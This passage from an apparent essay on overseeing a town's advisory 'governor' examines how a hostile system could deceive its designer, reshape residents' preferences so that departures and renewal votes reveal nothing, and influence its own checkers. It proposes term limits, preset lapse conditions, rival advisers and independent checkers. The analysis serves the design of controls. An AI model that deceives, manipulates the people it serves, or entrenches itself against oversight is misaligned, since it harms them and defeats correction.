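| Honest | The 40 who need it | 40 |
| Hostile | The 60 who do not | −60 |

Comparing the advice with established figures would therefore not expose the deception. The designer can, however, control how many people the system influences. If only 25 in 100 patients need treatment, and the extra fact singles out one patient in every 100, a hostile system can cause at most one wrong treatment per 100 patients, but an honest system can also help at most one. Letting the system influence more people improves the best possible result and makes the worst one worse.

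This kind of limit works less well when a decision is close to evenly balanced. If 50 in 100 patients need treatment, a system that learns one fact separating one patient from the other 99 can get the designer to treat either the one or the 99. A small lie about the one patient moves the designer's estimate of the average need among the rest just above or just below a half. A town that restricted its governor to rare cases might still be open to manipulation on choices where residents had no clear preference to begin with.

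The model supports caution about how many people a governor influences, but it suits medicine better than careers. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer has reliable past data and a fixed idea of success, both of which the resident's governor can affect.

### Leaving, renewing and choosing the checkers

The operator might say that none of this is necessary if residents can leave. A right to leave protects anyone who wants to use it. It can also discipline an organisation, because departing customers show managers that something is wrong, as Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). But the operator's governor removed the resident's main reason to leave when it removed her wish for a restaurant. The operator could serve people badly and lose few customers if its governor also taught them to like the result. Residents who still wanted to leave might find that the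 operator owned their flat, or that they had forgotten how to look for another.

A fixed term, for example three years unless residents renewed it, would at least prevent the governor from staying in power just because nobody acted. But an ordinary vote would be little evidence that the governor served residents if it had shaped their judgement. Suppose 90 per cent would approve whether or not it served them. A 60 per cent threshold would always renew its term and a 95 per cent threshold would always end it, so raising the threshold would not make the result more informative.

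Setting conditions in advance would help more. Before the governor took over, the town could decide that its authority over housing would lapse if more than a certain share of tenants lived in damp flats, whatever voters felt by then. Residents may later have good reasons to change the conditions, but they could delay any change until after the next renewal, so that the governor could not keep its authority by persuading them to lower the standard. The town would also need a plan for the months after a lapse, because a sudden end to the guidance would hurt people who had lost the habit of managing without it.

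Rival advisers can point out options that a governor has left out. One of them might have reminded the cook that she could still open a restaurant. Since she might never think to consult one, the rules could require anyone facing a change of career to hear from a rival before accepting the governor's plan. But rivals often make the same errors, and if they compete for customers' approval, they may flatter customers to win it.

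Finally, the town could bar the governor and its operator from choosing, paying or dismissing the people who check them. The ban should also cover the questions the checkers ask and the records they see, since an operator that controlled those could influence the checks without choosing the checkers. Residents could draw the checkers by lot from other towns, but they would probably rely on the governor's advice about which towns were independent, unless they had decided that before the governor arrived. The checkers would also need the power to suspend guidance while they investigated, which they could use once they had serious grounds for doubt, before they could prove that the governor was failing anyone.
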